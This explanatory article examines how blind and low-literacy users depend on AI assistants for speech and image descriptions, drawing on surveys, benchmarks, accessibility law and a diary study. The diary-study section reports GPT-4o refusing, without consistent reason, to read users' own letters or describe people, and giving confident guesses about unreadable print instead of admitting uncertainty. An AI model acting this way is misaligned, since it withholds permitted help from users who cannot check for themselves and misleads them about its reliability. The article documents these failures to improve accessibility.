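# AI assistants for blind and low-literacy users: speech, Braille and the risk of errors they cannot check

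## Using an AI assistant without sight or without reading

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Most descriptions of these assistants assume a user who types and reads. Blind people and people who cannot read instead speak a question and listen to the answer, read it in Braille if they know it, or point a phone's camera at something and ask the assistant to describe it. Assistants make mistakes, and a sighted reader catches many of them by glancing at the screen or at the thing being described, such as a packet. Someone who cannot see or read the packet has to catch them some other way.

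### Who the users are

At least 2.2 billion people have a near or distance vision impairment, according to the World Health Organization fact sheet *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023). That figure includes many people who only need glasses, such as the 826 million with uncorrected presbyopia, the loss of close focus that comes with age. Far fewer people are blind. *An analysis of the global, regional, and national burden of blindness* (Que, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 43.3 million, with another 295 million who have moderate to severe vision impairment. Global counts like these are produced by models. For example, the International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness publishes estimates that an expert group made in 2020 from 512 studies in 112 countries. "Blind and low-vision people" here means people who cannot see, or whose sight glasses and surgery cannot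 correct enough for ordinary print and screens. Many of them read well by listening or by touch.

People who cannot read are a different and larger group, and most of them can see. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, counts people as literate if they can read and write, with understanding, a short, simple sentence about everyday life. Some countries test people and others simply ask them, according to Montoya's *Measuring and Monitoring Literacy at the UIS*, so the figures are less reliable than they look. UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88% of adults were literate by this measure in 2024, up from 86% in 2015. The rate in sub-Saharan Africa was 69%. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* puts the number of adults and young people without basic literacy at 739 million, two-thirds of them women. People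 who meet UNESCO's definition can still struggle with a bank letter or the leaflet in a box of tablets.

Blind and low-literacy users overlap, probably more than the separate statistics suggest. WHO notes that most people with vision impairment are over 50 and that distance vision impairment is about four times as common in low- and middle-income regions as in rich ones. It also reports that more than 80% of near vision impairment is unaddressed in western, eastern and central sub-Saharan Africa. An older woman there who never learned to read may also be unable to see a small icon clearly.

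Many people who do not read already use their phones through speech. *Mujhe EMI bharna hai*, a field report from the Indian news site ThePrint, describes how Ujjivan, a bank that lends to informal workers, first assumed that an app with text in regional languages would be enough. Its staff then asked customers how they used their phones and learned that they sent voice notes and typed nothing. The bank built an app that pairs each function with a picture and a spoken label. Customers now log in once or twice a month, up from about once every six months.

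### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a woman asks her phone, "When does the clinic on Mill Road open on Friday?" Many assistants handle the question with a chain of separate programs. Speech recognition turns her speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and text-to-speech reads it aloud. Engineers call this chain a cascade, and *X-Talk* (2025) notes that it is still widely used. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends it to anyone who wants to inspect or change the text between stages.

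A voice assistant can mishear a user because the microphone also picks up street noise. It can also miss the end of a request, such as "on Friday", if it judges too early that the speaker has finished. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve voice systems with simulated callers who had tasks such as rebooking a flight. When the callers had a French accent, the share of tasks that the chained systems completed fell by 10 points on average. It fell by about as much with coffee-shop noise, and by 19 points with both. Many of the chained systems also failed to respond to very short utterances and to words that the caller spelled out. People usually correct a misheard name by spelling it, but a blind caller who does this may get no response, and a caller who never learned to write cannot spell the name.

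Speech recognition may then turn Mill Road into Hill Road. The standard measure of recognition errors is the word error rate, the number of words wrongly inserted, dropped or replaced, divided by the number of words spoken. The woman's question has ten words, so "Hill" for "Mill" gives an error rate of 10%. Replacing "the" with "a" would give the same rate but do no harm. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore scored names, dates and codes separately. Across their seven chained systems, accuracy on those items correlated strongly with the share of tasks completed (0.93). Systems that got fewer than 70% of them right completed 37% of tasks, against 60% for the others. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes one such failure. The correct answer to a question about a mountie in a subway was Toronto, but the recogniser wrote "Amante" for "mountie", which removed the clue to Canada,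 and the system answered New York.

The language model receives only the text. If the text says "Hill Road", the model will answer fluently about Hill Road. If it has no record of the clinic, it may produce opening hours that no source supports, an error known as hallucination. The language model can make mistakes even when the transcript is perfect. Billa compared a model that takes in speech directly with a chain built on the same language model. On a news-sorting task, 81% of the mistakes the two systems shared came after both had got the words right.

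In the last step, a synthetic voice reads the text aloud. The opening hours may be written as "8:30-12", and the speech software has to interpret the hyphen correctly. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (2026), a test of Chinese news reading, notes that a synthetic voice can read a sports score such as 96-91 as a range, or an aircraft's model number as a negative number. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a test of difficult written forms, including dates, prices, serial numbers and units. The best system, which was the developers' own, read 65.7% of the English items and 68.7% of the Chinese ones correctly.

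The systems handle ordinary speech much better than that. In Bogavelli and colleagues' calls, they scored between 0.91 and almost 1 for speaking their intended words correctly, but the failures clustered in codes and numbers, where a wrong character leaves the rest of the sentence sounding normal. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) found a similar weakness in languages with little recorded speech to train on. Numbers, names and words mixed in from another language affected accuracy more than sentence length did, although some of the errors the paper counted came from the speech recogniser used to check the output.

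These errors add up over a call. Bogavelli and colleagues counted a call as accurate only if the system completed the task exactly, followed the rules and records closely enough, and spoke the key details correctly. The best of the twelve systems passed 50% of its calls. No system had more than a 28% chance of passing the same task five times in a row. The systems date from early 2026 and already have successors. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model with stronger reasoning, in May. The callers were simulated and had office tasks, so the figures don't show how often the systems would fail blind or non-literate users.

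### A photographed medicine label

If a blind man photographs a box of tablets and asks aloud how many to take, his question goes through every step above, and the photo adds more steps.

A blind user photographing a medicine box has to get the right side in focus, with the dose in the frame and no thumb over it. A multimodal model, which takes images or sound as well as text, then has to read the print. It can misread 0.5 mg as 5 mg or miss a line of small type. If blur hides the dose, the model can fill in a likely one, because it has learned what such labels usually contain. When the picture is that poor, the safe course is for the model to decline to answer and ask for another photograph.

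Even if the label is read correctly, the assistant may confuse the strength of each tablet with the number of tablets, since the two may be printed a few millimetres apart. The man may also have picked up the wrong box. The advice will then be dangerous even if every step works, and he will find out only if the answer includes the name of the medicine.

### Speech-to-speech models

Some newer assistants replace the chain with a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound with no intermediate text that a developer or user can inspect. Others use a mixed design. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, for example, a live model listens and speaks at the same time and hands the reasoning to a separate model.

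Conversation usually runs more smoothly with speech-to-speech models. Bogavelli and colleagues scored the three they tested at 0.82 to 0.83 for taking turns at the right moment, while the chained systems scored between 0.28 and 0.58. With the accent and the noise combined, the speech-to-speech models' task completion stayed within five points of its level in clean audio. They broke the company's rules in more conversations, perhaps partly because they finished more conversations and so had more chances to break one.

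Billa found the opposite about noise. The study tested older, mostly smaller models that take in speech and write text, and chains that used Whisper, a strong speech recogniser. In loud background chatter, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 points at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, while the best chain lost 2.6. Which design copes better seems to depend on the systems compared. Billa also recovered the words of the transcript from inside two of the models. One of them, Ultravox, behaved much like a chain. When it and its matching chain both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same one 96% of the time. So a model with no visible transcript can still go wrong over one misheard word.

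The transcript is a less reliable check with speech-to-speech than in a chain. In a chain, the language model works from the text shown on the screen. With speech-to-speech, a separate recogniser writes the transcript, and OpenAI advises developers in its documentation to treat it as "a rough guide". The screen can show Mill Road when the model has answered about Hill Road, and a blind user who checks the transcript letter by letter will not find the error.

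### Reading by ear and by finger

A screen reader is software that speaks what is on a screen, including buttons and menus. The user moves through the text by heading, line, word or letter, and sets the speed of the voice. The software can also send the text to a Braille display, a device whose pins rise and fall to form Braille cells under the fingers, usually one line at a time. Speech and Braille output both need text, so a photograph with no written description gives the user almost nothing.

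A still page works like a small database that the reader searches by moving the eyes, according to *The Sound Manifesto*, an essay on sound in computing from 2000. Speech arrives in one order at one pace, so a listener cannot skim ahead to the dose or look back at it, and has to remember any number the voice has spoken. *Rewriting the Script* (2023), a study of spoken instructions, draws on work that found memory for spoken words fades faster than memory for things seen. It therefore favours short, separate steps over text read out verbatim. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that reading text results aloud unchanged takes the listener more effort. It also notes that people remember the first and last items of a list best and the middle ones worst, so a listener may forget a warning placed halfway through a long spoken answer.

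Screen reader users avoid some of the limits of sound because they can replay a line, one character at a time if necessary. Braille readers avoid more of them, since the words stay under their fingers until they move on. These limits most affect people listening on a phone call and people who have the text on screen but cannot read it.

### What each group can check

The table sets out what a person can check alone, with no sighted or literate helper nearby.

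| | The object itself | The printed label | The transcript and written answer | The spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, hearing, uses a screen reader | By touch, smell and weight, but not colour or print | Only if it carries Braille | Yes, letter by letter | Yes, and can often replay it |
| Non-literate, sighted | Yes | Can see it but not read it; may know the numerals, a logo or a colour | No | Yes, by listening or asking again |
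| Deafblind, reads Braille | By touch and smell | Only if it carries Braille | Yes, on a Braille display | No |

People with low vision fall between the first two rows. The same person may read a label under strong magnification on a good day and need a screen reader on a bad one.

The blind man with the tablets can check exactly what the assistant wrote, down to the decimal point, but he cannot tell from this whether it matches the box. A sighted man who cannot read has the opposite problem. If the answer mentions pink capsules and he is holding white tablets, he knows at once that something is wrong, but he will miss a wrong dose for the right tablets. A deafblind person without a Braille display can hardly use the assistant unless another person signs or spells into their hand.

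Good design can let users check a step that they otherwise could not. In ThePrint's report, a customer tells an app that he wants to pay his loan instalment, and it opens the payment screen, where he can see whether it understood him. Another service in the report lets people send money by phone call. The caller speaks the recipient's number and the amount and keys in a PIN, and the bank rings back to confirm. A customer who cannot read a transcript can catch a misheard amount on the confirmation call if it repeats the amount and the recipient's number and the customer can remember both while listening.

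## A survey of blind users in the United States

In 2025 the American Foundation for the Blind, a non-profit organisation, asked US adults how they used AI and whether its mistakes had ever hurt them. Between 1 July and 15 October, 1,735 people completed the survey, 1,070 of whom had a disability or long-term health condition. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), published in March, gives the main results. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), published in August, re-examines the answers about image descriptions and captions and gives fuller figures on blind users.

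### Who answered

The American Foundation for the Blind wrote the questions in plain language with advice from 19 disability organisations, and people could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. Any adult living in the United States could take part, according to the Foundation's *New AFB Survey Seeks Better Understanding of AI Usage*. Advocacy groups helped spread the invitation. Access Ready Strategic (2025), for example, put the survey link in a press release.

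The respondents chose to take part, and they were an unusual group. About 72% had at least a bachelor's degree and 84% had a job. Blind people with no internet connection and no contact with an advocacy group probably never heard of the survey. Silverman and colleagues describe the sample as people who used AI at least occasionally, so it may also leave out people who gave up on AI after a bad mistake. The survey provides almost no evidence about people who cannot read, because only 18 respondents had left school without finishing high school.

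### Uses and perceived accuracy

The Foundation asked whether people had used AI to turn pictures into text, either to describe an image or to read print aloud. That wording covers text-reading apps as well as chatbots that can discuss a photograph, so the results combine different technologies. Hanuschock and Silverman excluded people who skipped the follow-up questions or whose later answers showed that they did not use such tools, which left 622 users. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision, 168 were sighted people with other disabilities and 164 had no disability.

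Reading text was the most common use of AI among blind and low-vision people, at 93%. They also used it to describe photographs (78%) and their surroundings (78%), and to find out details of objects, such as what was in a can (76%). Among sighted users, 60% used it to read text and 44% to describe scenes. The two groups differed much more in how often they used it, with 51% of blind and low-vision users asking for descriptions at least once a day, against 9% of sighted users.

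Of all 622 users, 8% rated the descriptions extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate and 29% somewhat accurate. Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to choose "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%). For captions, which turn speech into text, disabled users were less likely to choose it (50% against 59%).

Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in descriptions. This makes sense for blind users, who cannot compare a description with the picture. But deaf users cannot compare a caption with the sound either, and only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing, so most of the caption ratings came from people who could hear. Descriptions may also have been rated highly because blind users mostly read print with these tools, which may get print right more often than street scenes. The ratings record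 users' confidence rather than the number of errors, which the diary study in the next section measured.

### Mistakes that people noticed

The Foundation asked users whether AI had ever made a mistake that "hurt them or made their life harder". Among blind and low-vision users of descriptions, 61 of 290 (21%) said yes, compared with 29 of 332 sighted users (9%). The question covers minor harms, such as a wasted afternoon, as well as serious ones, such as a dangerous dose of medicine.

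Some of the mistakes could have been serious. One respondent used AI to read tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The AI got some of the information badly wrong, and the respondent avoided serious filing errors only by checking with a person. Another asked for the directions on a tube of ointment, and the AI answered, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent caught the error at once because the directions made no sense for an ointment, and decided to confirm such labels with a person from then on. If the AI had said to apply the ointment four times a day when the label said twice, the respondent could not have detected the error from the tube.

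In a third case, a blind or low-vision job applicant taking a test that involved reasoning from pictures asked ChatGPT, through Apple's voice assistant Siri, what the pictures showed. The descriptions kept changing, so the applicant could tell that something was wrong but not which description to believe. The applicant thinks this may be why they didn't get the job.

Silverman and colleagues found that 82% of blind and low-vision users of voice assistants dictated messages through them, compared with 54% of sighted users. One respondent's assistant misheard a message and sent profanity to a colleague. Others' assistants called former partners or emergency services by mistake. Some assistants carried out commands without speaking the result, so blind users were unsure whether anything had happened.

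The 21% includes only people who discovered a harmful mistake. Someone who takes the wrong dose after a misreading and blames the effects on their illness would answer no to the Foundation's question. The survey cannot show how many people were harmed without finding out.

### Why blind users report more harm

Hanuschock and Silverman offer two explanations for the gap between 21% and 9%. Blind users often cannot confirm a description by looking. They may also use descriptions for medical and financial papers, which a sighted person would read directly.

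Frequency of use could explain the gap just as well. Suppose a daily user asks for 30 descriptions a month, a weekly user for four and everyone else for one. On the report's figures, blind and low-vision users would have asked for about four times as many descriptions as sighted users, but they were only 2.4 times as likely to report harm. The estimate is rough, partly because the report's percentages for sighted users add up to 110%, but it suggests that blind and low-vision users reported less harm per description, perhaps because they are careful or because they miss more of the errors.

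The answers about captions also help test the explanations, since deaf people cannot check a caption against the sound. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts in the August report. The report itself gives 9% for sighted people with other disabilities and 15% for hearing people with other disabilities.

| Tool and group | Users | Reported a harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions: blind or low-vision | 290 | 61 (21%) |
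| Descriptions: sighted, other disability | 168 | 14 (8%) |
| Descriptions: no disability | 164 | 15 (9%) |
| Captions: deaf or hard of hearing | 54 | 13 (24%) |
| Captions: hearing, other disability | 473 | 57 (12%) |
| Captions: no disability | 315 | 14 (4%) |

Deaf and hard-of-hearing users reported harm from captions most often, as one would expect if the cause were being unable to check them against the original speech. But there were only 13 of these users, and they also used captions more, with 54% using them daily compared with 20% of hearing users. Hearing people with other disabilities reported harm nearly three times as often as people with no disability, although both groups could listen to the original, so being unable to hear it cannot fully explain the harm. Some hearing people with disabilities may find speech hard to follow, or may depend on captions at work more than other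 people do.

With descriptions, sighted people with other disabilities did no worse than people with no disability, which suggests that something about sight loss in particular matters. But sight loss affects how people check answers, how often they use an assistant and what kinds of documents they need help with. The published figures don't link each mistake to a task, so they can't show whether the same tax form caused more harm to blind users than to sighted users.

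Self-reporting makes the problem worse. Being unable to check lets more errors through, which raises the reported figures, but it also hides some errors from the person answering, which lowers them. A blind user who gets a better way of checking might therefore report more mistakes the following year, even though fewer of them did any damage. People with a bad experience may also have been keener to answer, and the Foundation may have reached blind and nondisabled respondents through different channels. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving blind and sighted people the same documents, with and without a means of checking, and recording the errors each group acted on.

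### Privacy

People who check with a sighted person have to show that person the document. The Foundation therefore asked users of descriptions whether they would choose an AI tool or a human reader for sensitive information. 60% preferred the AI if it did not save or share the images, with no difference between disabled and nondisabled users. Only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users preferred it if it shared the images with a technology company.

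Silverman and colleagues split the answers by sight instead. Among blind and low-vision users, 60% preferred the AI when it kept nothing and 16% when it shared the images. The figures for sighted users were 55% and 21%. Hanuschock and Silverman contrast these results with a common assumption that disabled people will trade privacy for access.

The questions were hypothetical, and people do not always act on the preferences they state. An assistant that runs on a company's servers has to receive a photograph before it can describe it, and many users may not know what happens to the picture afterwards. About 55% of respondents considered AI slightly or much less private than working with humans, and 16% considered it more private.

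Wanting privacy can also make errors harder to catch. The respondent with the tax forms found the errors by asking a person. Someone who prefers AI so that a neighbour won't see their income gives up that check on the kind of document where mistakes do the most harm.

### The Foundation's recommendations

The two reports end with many recommendations for developers, employers and governments. On accuracy, the Foundation wants developers to improve descriptions, have their tools express uncertainty, and warn users against relying on AI for matters such as transport safety and medical information. It also wants users to be able to confirm answers, which it says is especially hard for blind people reading AI descriptions. The reports do not specify how users would do this. The section on checking an AI's answer describes methods that blind people already use.

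Respondents wanted the phone to tell them to move the camera left or right when taking a photograph, and one totally blind respondent wanted it to turn on its light automatically. The Foundation therefore recommends sounds or vibrations that help users frame the picture. It also asks developers not to censor descriptions without the user's consent, and to employ disabled people as designers and testers.

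To protect privacy, the Foundation recommends processing data on the user's device and giving users clear controls over how companies use it. It also recommends that companies handling sensitive information let users switch easily to a human agent. It asks governments for enforceable rules on data security and on AI in high-stakes decisions, such as hiring and health benefits.

### What accessibility law requires

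The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), has applied since 28 June 2025 to a fixed list of products and services, including phones, cash machines, e-readers, consumer banking and online shopping. The list does not name AI assistants. A bank's chatbot would seem to fall under the Act as part of the banking service, but the position of ChatGPT or Claude is less clear. The European Union defines e-commerce as online services that a consumer requests "with a view to concluding a consumer contract". This plainly covers the page where someone buys a subscription, but it is less clear whether it covers the conversation that follows. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt, so a small firm that makes a description app might have no obligations to its users under the Act.

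Companies covered by the Act must offer at least one way of using a product or service without sight. A product that uses speech must have an alternative to speech, which matters to deafblind people who read Braille. It must also connect to assistive technology and protect users' privacy when they use its accessibility features. The privacy requirement is close to what the Foundation requested, at least for features built into a phone. Websites and apps must be "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust", four principles from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites.

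None of these rules requires an answer to be correct. "Understandable" refers to how a company presents information. An app with well-labelled buttons could clearly read out a wrong instruction, such as "chew 4 tablets", and still meet the requirements.

In April 2024 the US Justice Department required state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet level AA of WCAG 2.1, including material that contractors provide. In April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave governments another year. Those serving 50,000 people or more now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones until 26 April 2028. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) similarly extended the deadlines in that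 department's rule for organisations it funds. Those with 15 or more employees now have until 11 May 2027. As of late 2026, neither rule yet requires anyone to meet the WCAG standard, but the general ban on disability discrimination still applies.

One of the Justice Department's reasons for the extension was that generative AI cannot yet reliably repair inaccessible content in bulk. The National Federation of the Blind had opposed any delay, arguing that it would severely harm disabled people. The department also plans to look for ways to make compliance cheaper, according to the National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026), so the terms could change again. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, still considers the new timetable tight.

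The Justice Department's rule covers a chatbot on a city's website, even if the city bought it from a private supplier. It does not cover private businesses, so it does not apply to the assistant on a blind person's own phone. The closest WCAG comes to a rule about accuracy is its requirement that pictures on a website have a text alternative that serves an equivalent purpose. A council that published a flood map with a wrong AI-written description would probably breach that requirement. But it applies only to what the council publishes, not to a resident's own photograph of a medicine label.

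These laws also leave out many people who cannot read. The Directive protects people with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments, which does not cover people who cannot read only because they never went to school. A sighted customer who cannot read may still benefit when a bank adds speech to its app for blind customers, but has no right to it under the Directive.

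## A diary study of an assistant that describes photographs

A Cornell University team studied 20 blind and low-vision people using a phone app that described their photographs and answered questions about them. Each participant used the app for two weeks between October and December 2024. The researchers then compared the app's answers with the photos to count mistakes the participants had not noticed, which a survey would miss. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025) gave early results from 60 diary entries, and the team presented the full study in April 2026 at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers.

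### What the participants did

The app, VisionPal, ran on GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI. The team built its own app because researchers could not use commercial ones, such as Be My AI, to collect what people photographed and asked. They modelled it on Microsoft's Seeing AI. When a participant took a photo, VisionPal sent it to GPT-4o with a prompt for one sentence that would be useful to a blind person and leave out the obvious. The participant could then ask follow-up questions about the photo. Finally, the participant filled in a short questionnaire, rating their satisfaction and trust, with space to say what they had wanted to know.

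The team kept the first description short so that people would ask for more. The researchers suggested at least one entry a day and sent daily reminders. They told participants not to base any critical decision only on the app's answers. After the two weeks, they interviewed each person for 60 to 90 minutes.

Participants made 551 entries and completed the questionnaire for 446 of them. About two-thirds of the entries came from homes. One man who was moving house used the app to find particular boxes. A Paralympic athlete used it to check that her guide dog was still beside the treadmill, and a potter asked how his pieces would look to a sighted person. About one entry in six contained sensitive material, such as faces and medical or financial papers.

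### How the researchers scored the answers

The researchers gave each first description 3 points if it contained no hallucination, 2 if it contained one and 1 if it contained two or more. In the paper's example, a photo shows the seat labels on an aeroplane's overhead locker. A description with the wrong seat number scores 2, and one that also gets the colour of a suitcase wrong scores 1. A wrong seat number therefore lowers the score as much as a wrong colour does, and omissions don't lower it at all.

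Participants asked 626 follow-up questions, and the researchers judged that 549 of them could be answered from the photo. A photo of a cat, for example, can show whether it is asleep but not what it is feeling. The accuracy figures cover only the 549 answerable questions, so they leave out those the assistant should have declined to answer.

| VisionPal's response | Questions | Share of 549 |
|---|---|---|
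| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| Partly correct (incomplete, but nothing false) | 35 | 6% |
| Partly incorrect (some true, some false) | 43 | 8% |
| Incorrect | 79 | 14% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 11% |
| No response, because of a technical failure | 18 | 3% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 1% |

### Good descriptions and weaker answers

The first descriptions averaged 2.91 out of 3, and about 92% of them contained no hallucination. The follow-up answers were much worse. VisionPal gave false information in 122 of them (22.2%) and withheld 59 (10.8%). Excluding refusals and failures, 26% of VisionPal's 468 answers contained something false.

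The team thinks the cause is probably how developers train these models. During training, people rate a model's answers, and they may prefer a helpful-sounding answer to "I'm not sure", so the model learns to guess. The team did not test this explanation. It also cites research showing that models become less reliable as conversations grow longer, but that can't explain much here, since participants asked fewer than two questions per conversation on average.

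The gap may have a simpler explanation. The model can leave details out of a first description, so when asked for one sentence about a tin, it can call it a tin of soup and be right. If the user then asks how much salt the soup contains, the model has to find one number in small type on a curved surface. The scoring widens the gap, because a description that omits the small type still gets full marks.

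The results for different kinds of question fit this explanation fairly well. VisionPal correctly answered 77% of questions about visible features such as colour, 68% of those that asked it to confirm something, and 58% of those that asked it to name something. It did worst with print. Nearly a third of its answers about the location of objects were wrong or partly wrong, but participants asked only 21 such questions. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, describes a similar weakness in a test of reaching for objects, where a cloud-based model gave wrong directions more often than a system that ran locally.

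### Reading print and numbers

Participants asked 156 questions about text or graphics, more than about anything else. VisionPal answered 64 of these correctly or partly correctly, gave false information in response to 54 (34.6%), declined 28 (17.9%) and gave no usable response to the other 10. Questions about text or graphics made up 28% of all questions but accounted for 44% of the false answers. Excluding refusals and failures, 46% of the answers to these questions contained something false.

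Many of the errors involved numbers. VisionPal gave wrong oven temperatures, cooking times and portion sizes, and it misread medicine doses. One participant often photographed food packaging for the cooking instructions, and the app sometimes got the number of servings wrong or left out a step.

Someone holding a box of tablets usually needs to know more than one thing, such as the name of the medicine, its strength and how often to take it. If each answer has a 34.6% chance of containing an error, the chance that all three are free of errors is 0.654 × 0.654 × 0.654, or about 28%, so the chance of at least one error is about 72%. With the 46% error rate for answers actually given, it rises to 84%.

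This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. They probably aren't when all three answers come from the same photo, because a blurred photo could make them all wrong. If the errors always came together, the chance of at least one would be only 34.6%, so the true figure is probably between that and 72%. The 34.6% error rate also covers menus, letters and signs, so the rate for medicine labels alone could be higher or lower.

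Newer models still seem to have trouble with medicines. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four of them on 200 Indian prescriptions. All four scored at least 20 points lower on the table of medicines than on the rest of the prescription, though part of the gap is due to stricter marking of the table.

### Why these errors are hard to notice

If the app reads 200 mg on a label as 100 mg, the mistake sounds plausible because both are ordinary tablet strengths. The same is true if it reads the house number on a letter as 41 instead of 14, or a pie's cooking time as 25 minutes instead of 35. The user in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey could spot the error because ointments aren't chewed, but a wrong number is seldom that easy to recognise.

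A wrong number is harder to notice in a longer answer. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) found that GPT-4V, the model before GPT-4o, wrote 1.7 times as much as people experienced in describing images. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) notes that small errors are difficult to detect in long, otherwise correct descriptions. It also cites evidence that blind and low-vision people find such answers plausible more often than sighted people do.

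The VisionPal participants caught some errors, usually because they had another source of information. The app told one participant that the printer he was setting up had Braille markings. It had none, and he challenged the claim. Another got the wrong seat number for a flight and found out during boarding. But a cook can't tell from a ready meal itself that the packet said 35 minutes, and an undercooked pie could have several causes.

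Even people who suspect an error may blame themselves for it. In the interviews described in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often attributed small errors to their own lighting or camera angle and assumed the model was working properly. Someone who thinks this way will probably retake the photo, which is sensible if the photo was bad but won't help much if the model misreads clear print.

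### Trust compared with the earlier study

The same team had already run a diary study with an older kind of AI. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave 16 blind and low-vision people an app that used Microsoft's image-captioning model. The app produced one description per photo. It could detect text in a photo but couldn't read it, and users couldn't ask it questions.

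| | Earlier study | VisionPal |
|---|---|---|
| People and entries analysed | 16 people, 316 entries | 20 people, 551 entries |
| Read text and answered questions | No | Yes |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 1.95 out of 3 | 2.91 out of 3 |
| Trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |
| Satisfaction | 2.76 out of 5 | 4.13 out of 5 |

The two trust scales have different lengths. The team converts the newer score to 3.07 out of 4, which assumes that a step means the same on both scales. If the lowest possible score is instead set to 0 and the highest to 100, trust rose from 48 to 69, while the accuracy of descriptions doubled from 48 to 96.

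On those numbers, trust rose more slowly than reliability. But the researchers changed how they measured accuracy. In the earlier study they scored how well a description matched what a sighted person would see, so one that missed the main subject could lose marks. In the later study they counted only false statements. That change must explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of a jump this large.

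The comparison also doesn't cover print, because the earlier app couldn't read text and nobody had reason to trust it to. VisionPal could read text, but nearly half of its answers about text contained something false. Participants noticed some of these errors, and they gave low ratings more often when they wanted text read than for other purposes. Still, they gave a trust score of 1 or 2 to only 26 of the 446 entries they rated. These 26 entries can't be matched one by one with the 122 false answers, because some conversations contained several false answers and others had no rating. But the difference is large enough to suggest that many false answers went unnoticed or didn't matter to the person.

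Low satisfaction scores often came from people who already knew something about the right answer, and low trust scores typically came from people who checked the answer straight away, for example by acting on it. The ratings are therefore poor evidence about errors that nobody discovered. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), a paper on helping blind readers with scientific documents, argues that researchers should assess separately whether an answer seems helpful, whether it is correct and how easily the reader can check it. VisionPal did well on seeming helpful but much less well on correctness.

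Mistakes were easier to spot with the older app, because its captions were often crude. One participant in the earlier study photographed a church pew and heard that it was a wooden cabinet with a white device on it. She worked out that the "device" was probably paper, the notes for a sermon, and rated the description highly. In 101 of that study's 316 entries, participants said they didn't trust the description at all, and the researchers judged that 114 captions did not match the photo.

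People also learned how far to trust that app by testing it. Gonzalez and colleagues found that participants took 12% of the photos to test the app on things they already knew, such as a kitchen sink full of dishes. This works if the app is about as reliable with familiar objects as with everything else. VisionPal described objects well but read print badly, so someone who tested it on the sink would have trusted it too much to read a medicine label.

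One VisionPal participant gradually stopped cross-checking the answers after the app had been right many times. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), who interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people in the United States for *More Than Just Access*, similarly warn that trust built up in casual use may carry over to tasks where a mistake matters. Most of their interviewees tried to prevent this by taking medical and financial questions to a human. Some VisionPal users were wary too, and one "never fully trusted the app".

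### Refusals that followed no clear rule

When VisionPal declined to read text, it was usually because the model had classed the content as sensitive. Its refusals were inconsistent. It read out one participant's letter in full, including details of his salary payments, but refused to read another's letter or envelope. It refused to tell one woman about gender or eye colour, but described two other people's own appearance to them. One man got past the restriction by accident when his request to describe a man came out as "Discord a man there".

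The team's instructions to the model did not restrict what it could read, so the refusals came from GPT-4o itself. It refused the kind of document that most blind and low-vision users in the Foundation's survey preferred to have read by an AI tool that stored nothing rather than by a person. When print was too unclear to read, VisionPal gave a confident answer instead of refusing. A user who had received several refusals might reasonably have assumed that the app would also refuse when it couldn't see properly.

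### How far the figures apply

All 20 participants had already used Seeing AI or Be My AI, all had iPhones and 18 lived in the United States. Beginners might take worse photos, which would raise the error rate, or ask simpler questions, which would lower it. Beginners would probably also notice fewer mistakes. Because participants were instructed not to make critical decisions, the study measured errors and not the harm they caused.

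The number of entries per person ranged from 5 to 62. Four people made 36% of the entries, and three people asked more than a quarter of the questions. The team adjusted its figures on goals and locations so that heavy users would not dominate, but did not adjust its accuracy figures. If a few people photographed a lot of food packaging, they would have raised the overall error rate. Commercial apps may also do better than VisionPal, which gave its model only a short request for a one-sentence description.

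The error rates describe an assistant from late 2024. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, ChatGPT stopped offering GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, two months before the team presented its results. Developers can still use the version of GPT-4o that VisionPal ran on, but OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 and recommends a GPT-6 model instead. Testing a current model on the same photos and questions would show how much of the gap between describing and answering remains.

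### Nine behaviours for a visual assistant

The team concludes that describing a picture and helping someone with it are separate skills. It calls the second the "visual assistant" skill and divides it into nine behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Neutral factual communication | Say "a slice of pepperoni pizza" and leave out "delicious-looking" |
| Adaptive communication | Agree early on how long the answers should be and which words and signals to use |
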